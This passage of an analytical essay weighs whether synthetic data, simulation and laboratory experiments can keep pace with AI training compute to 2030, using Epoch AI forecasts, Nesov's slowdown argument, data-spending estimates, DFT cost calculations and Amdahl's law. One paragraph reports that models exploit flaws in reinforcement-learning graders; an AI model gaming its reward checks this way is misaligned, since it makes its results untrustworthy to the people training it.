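| Growing a small piece of brain-like tissue from stem cells | Several months |
| A standard cancer-risk study in rats | 2 years |
| The life of a laboratory mouse | 2 to 3 years |
| Measuring five-year survival after cancer treatment | 5 years, plus recruiting patients |

Suppose an experiment on cells takes ten days, three for handling and measuring and seven for the cells to grow. Robots that work ten times faster would cut it to 7.3 days, so a laboratory could run it 50 times a year instead of 36. But if the robots could also handle a hundred times as many dishes, each run would produce a hundred times as much data.

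Researchers can sometimes speed up the process itself. Manufacturers test how plastic packaging ages by heating it, often assuming that the chemical reactions involved double in speed for every 10°C:

test time = real time / 2^(extra degrees / 10)

If a plastic ages twice as fast with every 10°C rise in temperature, a year of ageing at 25°C takes about 46 days at 55°C. This rule fails if the heat softens the plastic or starts a reaction that would not happen at room temperature, so manufacturers also keep samples at normal temperatures and check them over time. Biologists who study ageing use roundworms, which live for only two or three weeks, but a drug that extends a worm's life may do nothing for a person.

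Doctors face the same problem when they use an early sign in place of a long-term result. In 2008 American regulators approved the drug Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed the growth of tumours. Further trials found a smaller delay and no evidence that patients lived longer, and regulators withdrew the approval in 2011.

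## Whether generated data can be scaled up by 2030

Whether generated data can keep up with training compute through 2030 depends largely on the kind of data. Some kinds need little more than chips and electricity, while others also need experts, robots or time. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reports that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that rate continued, compute would grow several hundredfold by the end of 2030. In the same period, a laboratory that started now could finish only two consecutive two-year rat studies.

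### What Epoch's forecasts assume

In its 2024 analysis of the limits on training, Epoch AI estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030. Epoch left out synthetic data (here mostly text that language models write for other models) because the evidence was mixed, but it did estimate the resources needed to generate such data.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with N parameters on D tokens, using ten times the compute of its best existing model. On the Chinchilla law, the existing model has about N/√10 parameters. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Letting the older model reason step by step makes it about ten times as expensive to run, but by Epoch's estimate improves its output as much as ten times more training compute would. Writing the new training set therefore takes about

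2 × (N/√10) × D × 10 ≈ 6.3 × N × D

Training on the generated data takes 6 × N × D FLOP. Generating the data and training on it together take about twice the compute that natural text would need. If compute grows fourfold a year, that delays any given model by only six months.

Epoch called this estimate very speculative, and the overhead could be much larger. DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute to play AlphaGo Zero's games as to train the network. At that ratio, a developer with 2 × 10^29 FLOP would have about 2 × 10^27 for training.

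Epoch's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, gives synthetic data a bigger role. Epoch expects scaling to continue even without more human text if either synthetic data or images and video prove useful enough. Its best example is R1, for which DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems into trillions of tokens of attempted solutions. Epoch also expects physical research to advance proportionally less than digital research by 2030. Any drug that regulators approve by then is probably already in development.

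These forecasts suggest that a large supply of generated text would be affordable, but they provide much less evidence about simulated physics or laboratory results. They are also conditional on the data proving useful, which is the main point in dispute.

### If spending stops growing

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay by Vladimir Nesov on the forum LessWrong, argues that compute will soon grow much more slowly. By his figures, the largest training systems became about 160 times more powerful between 2022 and 2026, which is a factor of 3.55 a year. Better and cheaper chips account for a factor of only about 1.4 a year, and the rest came from higher spending. If the cost of a system keeps rising by a factor of 2.35 a year, it will reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov doubts that anyone will pay $770 billion unless AI has passed some major threshold in ability by then.

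Growth would then fall to 1.4 times a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase that he expects between 2022 and 2028 would take

ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

He expects text to run short at about the same time. Many current models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which saves compute but requires more data. He estimates that training such a model in 2028 could use 1,400 trillion tokens, several times Epoch's estimate of the effective stock.

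Nesov also doubts that reinforcement learning will fill the gap, because it may mostly bring out abilities the model already has. He cites tests in which models trained this way solved fewer problems than the originals when both had many attempts. Most of the tests by Cheng and colleagues had the same result. But Epoch AI has noted that there is little public data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

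Readers of the essay mostly questioned the size and timing of the slowdown. One estimated from chip supply that compute would still grow by a factor of about 1.56 a year. Another expected no visible slowdown in AI progress until 2031 or 2032, because developers take years to make full use of new computers.

Spending has so far kept rising fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI projects $121 billion of compute spending by 2028. These figures make Nesov's $140 billion system more believable, but they don't cover what happens afterwards. Epoch also calculated in June 2026 that five of the largest technology companies would soon invest more than their operations bring in, so further growth will depend more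 on borrowing and outside investors.

Construction may also slow the scale-up. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing the resulting model. That would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

### What developers pay for data

In *A Stargate for Data*, Will Depue, who has worked at OpenAI, expects AI developers to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. He estimates that data suppliers now sell roughly $7 billion a year, not counting what developers spend in-house. Growing from $7 billion to $100 billion in four years would mean almost doubling every year. He calls growth of more than tenfold "quite reasonable", but tenfold growth would give only $70 billion.

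Depue assumes that free text is running out, that no breakthrough will let models learn from far less data, and that developers will spend on data in proportion to compute because the two matter equally. The last assumption is the weakest. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a hundred times more compute calls for only ten times more tokens, so data's share of the budget would shrink if the price per token stayed the same. His forecast therefore holds only if data becomes much more expensive. He thinks it will, because developers increasingly want rare expert knowledge, and a dataset that takes a model from doing 99 per cent of a job to doing all of it could be worth a great deal.

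Most of this money would buy human work and private records, so even if Depue's forecast proves right, it is not a forecast of spending on simulation or experiment. One reader replied that simulating physical and biological systems could also provide new data, but warned that people can't simulate a cell until they understand it well enough to model it.

Tasks for reinforcement learning are closer to generated data, since people write each task once and models can then attempt it any number of times. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000.

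Estimates of total spending differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in the following year. The investment firm Wing VC estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was paying suppliers of coding and computer-use environments tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. The first figure was a plan and the second covers only some suppliers, so actual total spending could be well between them.

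A billion dollars a year for environments would be about 8 per cent of what Anthropic spends on compute for training, research and internal use, at its rate in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that spending at $5.93 billion or more for the six months. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives the company's operating expenses for 2025 as $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion went on compute and infrastructure. The remaining $5.3 billion covered all other expenses, including salaries, marketing and data.

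The company Mechanize, which sells these environments, argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers should pay more for each task. It assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, with every task used in five training runs:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 5 = $2,400

Mechanize has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it's true that a faulty $200 task could waste far more than $200 of computing.

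Under the same assumptions, a million tasks would cost $1 billion, at $1,000 each. The attempts at them would total 160 trillion tokens, about half of Epoch's estimate of the effective stock of human text, and would require another $2.4 billion of computing. A developer could pay for that today. But by Ord's calculation, a model would learn far less from those attempts than from the same amount of new human text.

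### A budget for simulated chemistry

Simulations of molecules give a clearer idea of what a training budget could buy. Suppose a developer sets aside a tenth of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest runs of 2025 by outside estimates. Berkeley Lab's launch figures for Open Molecules 2025 work out at 60 core-hours per DFT calculation. If a core does 5 × 10^10 FLOP a second, each calculation takes

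60 × 3,600 × 5 × 10^10 ≈ 10^16 FLOP

The tenth would pay for about 5 billion calculations, some 50 times as many as in Open Molecules. (That speed is close to the maximum for a modern core. At the slower speed assumed earlier, each calculation would take fewer FLOP and the budget would stretch five times further.)

The estimate of 5 billion calculations ignores how much slower AI chips are in double precision, which DFT mostly needs. The same budget would cover roughly 300 million calculations on H100s and fewer than 5 million on Blackwell Ultras, which is less than a twentieth of the number in Open Molecules. Emulating double precision with lower-precision arithmetic could recover some of the loss.

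The developer could instead spend the money on ordinary processors. A tenth of the training run would take about 35 million H100-hours at 40 per cent of top speed, which would cost $70 million at $2 an hour. At two cents per core-hour, $70 million would buy about 58 million DFT calculations, a little over half the number in Open Molecules. The full 5 billion calculations would cost about $6 billion and occupy 34 million cores for a year, more than four times as many as Fugaku has.

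So a large developer could generate a much bigger dataset than Open Molecules, but it would be a major project and might not gain the developer much. If molecules followed the curve that Minami and colleagues fitted for polymer density, 50 times more simulations would cut the part of the error that simulation can reduce by about 65 per cent, but would not change the transfer gap. A tenth of a 2 × 10^29 FLOP run in 2030 would be 400 times larger, but by then it would probably be better to use it for more accurate calculations than for more DFT.

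### How slow steps limit the gain

The shopping trip in If Anyone Builds It gives a simple way to estimate how much slow experiments matter. Travelling ten times faster makes the three-hour trip only 2.5 times faster, and even instant travel would make it only three times faster. In general, if a share f of the work keeps its old speed and the rest becomes s times faster, the gain is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

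which can never exceed 1/f. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. For research with a fixed experimental share, it gives:

| Share of time spent on experiments | Other work 10 times faster | Other work 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

When experiments take half the time, going from ten times faster thinking to a thousand times faster adds almost nothing.

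Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the share isn't fixed. Very fast thinkers would notice that they spent nearly all their time waiting, and would work on that problem first. Suppose a ten-year project has five years of thinking and five of experiments. Thinking a thousand times faster shortens it to just over five years. If better planning also removes nine out of ten rounds of experiments, the project takes about six months, a gain of nearly 20 times. Amodei's guess of a tenfold gain in biology falls between these two cases.

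The reply is right in principle, but how much it helps depends on which experiments remain. A planner would first remove the experiments that are easy to replace, leaving those that nobody can replace, such as a trial that must show whether patients survive for five years. In the four years to 2030, a laboratory could fit in about 145 successive ten-day experiments on cells, but only eight successive six-month experiments on animals. Needing fewer rounds would help most with the animal experiments, where there is also the least time to learn how to do without them.

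Slow steps limit discovery more than they limit the supply of data. A thousand laboratories running the same six-month experiment on different compounds would still produce a thousand times as much data as one.

### Power, chips, laboratories and checking

*AI in 2030* estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 will need about 10 gigawatts of power if the trend continues, more than almost any single power plant can supply. Epoch now estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt, so the facilities would cost around $380 billion. Developers can spread a run across several sites, and large power plants take two or three years to build. A new chip factory takes four or five years, so a shortage of chips could be harder to fix by 2030 than a shortage of power.

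These shortages affect simulation less directly. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so other companies and governments could use their share for science. DFT can also run on ordinary processors, which don't need the expensive memory that AI chips use.

Laboratory equipment looks cheap by comparison. A billion dollars would buy 500 copies of the A-Lab at its original price, not counting staff, buildings and materials. At 21 recipes a day each, they would test about 3.8 million recipes a year. Replacing the protein structures used to train AlphaFold would cost $14 billion, or about four months of Anthropic's recent compute spending. But producing them would take longer than four months at any price, because crystals take time to grow.

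Checking is probably the tightest constraint on useful data. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 5 per cent of wrong ones. Of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so only 17 per cent of the training data is correct. A million attempts give a hundred times more data with the same share of errors. Epoch warned in 2024 that imperfect checking could make the quality of synthetic data level off in this way, however much compute a developer uses.

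Barber and Denain's interviewees, who described the same problem from the supply side, said that finding experts to write tasks was fairly easy. Managing them and checking their work was hard, and it took many rounds of testing to stop models from exploiting flaws in the graders. Tasks also become less useful as models improve. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time, so better models need a steady supply of harder tasks with equally reliable checks. In a laboratory, the equivalent of a reliable check is a correct measurement, and measurement was the weak point of the A-Lab's first run.

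### Signs to watch

Better evidence for the simulation view would be a change in how many simulations it takes to match one measurement. By Minami and colleagues' fit, that number would rise from 221 to about 3,200 with ten times as many simulated polymers. If better simulators or larger networks kept it near 221, simulation would be scaling much better than it has so far. A stronger sign would be a general model that predicted unpublished laboratory results better after training on simulated physics. Driverless car companies could also report how many real miles they need before opening in a new city. If that number fell towards zero without more crashes, simulation would be replacing some real-world observation.

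If Silver and Sutton are right, agents will keep improving with their own experience after more human data has stopped helping. Researchers could test this by tracking how an agent's results change with the time it spends acting, using tasks it was never rewarded for. A good test for an agent trained in one laboratory would be materials made and measured by another. For language models, researchers could check whether training lets them solve many problems that the original model can't solve in a thousand attempts.

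The sceptics' case would be stronger if each successful drug or material still took as many rounds of experiments as it does now. Rising prices for expert-written tasks and robot demonstrations would also support their case, especially if developers kept buying them despite having cheap simulated alternatives.

Two of the forecasts can be checked sooner. If Depue is right and spending grows steadily, data suppliers' sales should reach about $14 billion in 2027 and $26 billion in 2028. If Nesov is right, the computing power of the largest training systems will grow by a factor of only about 1.4 a year once their cost stops rising, unless AI has earned enough by then to pay for more.
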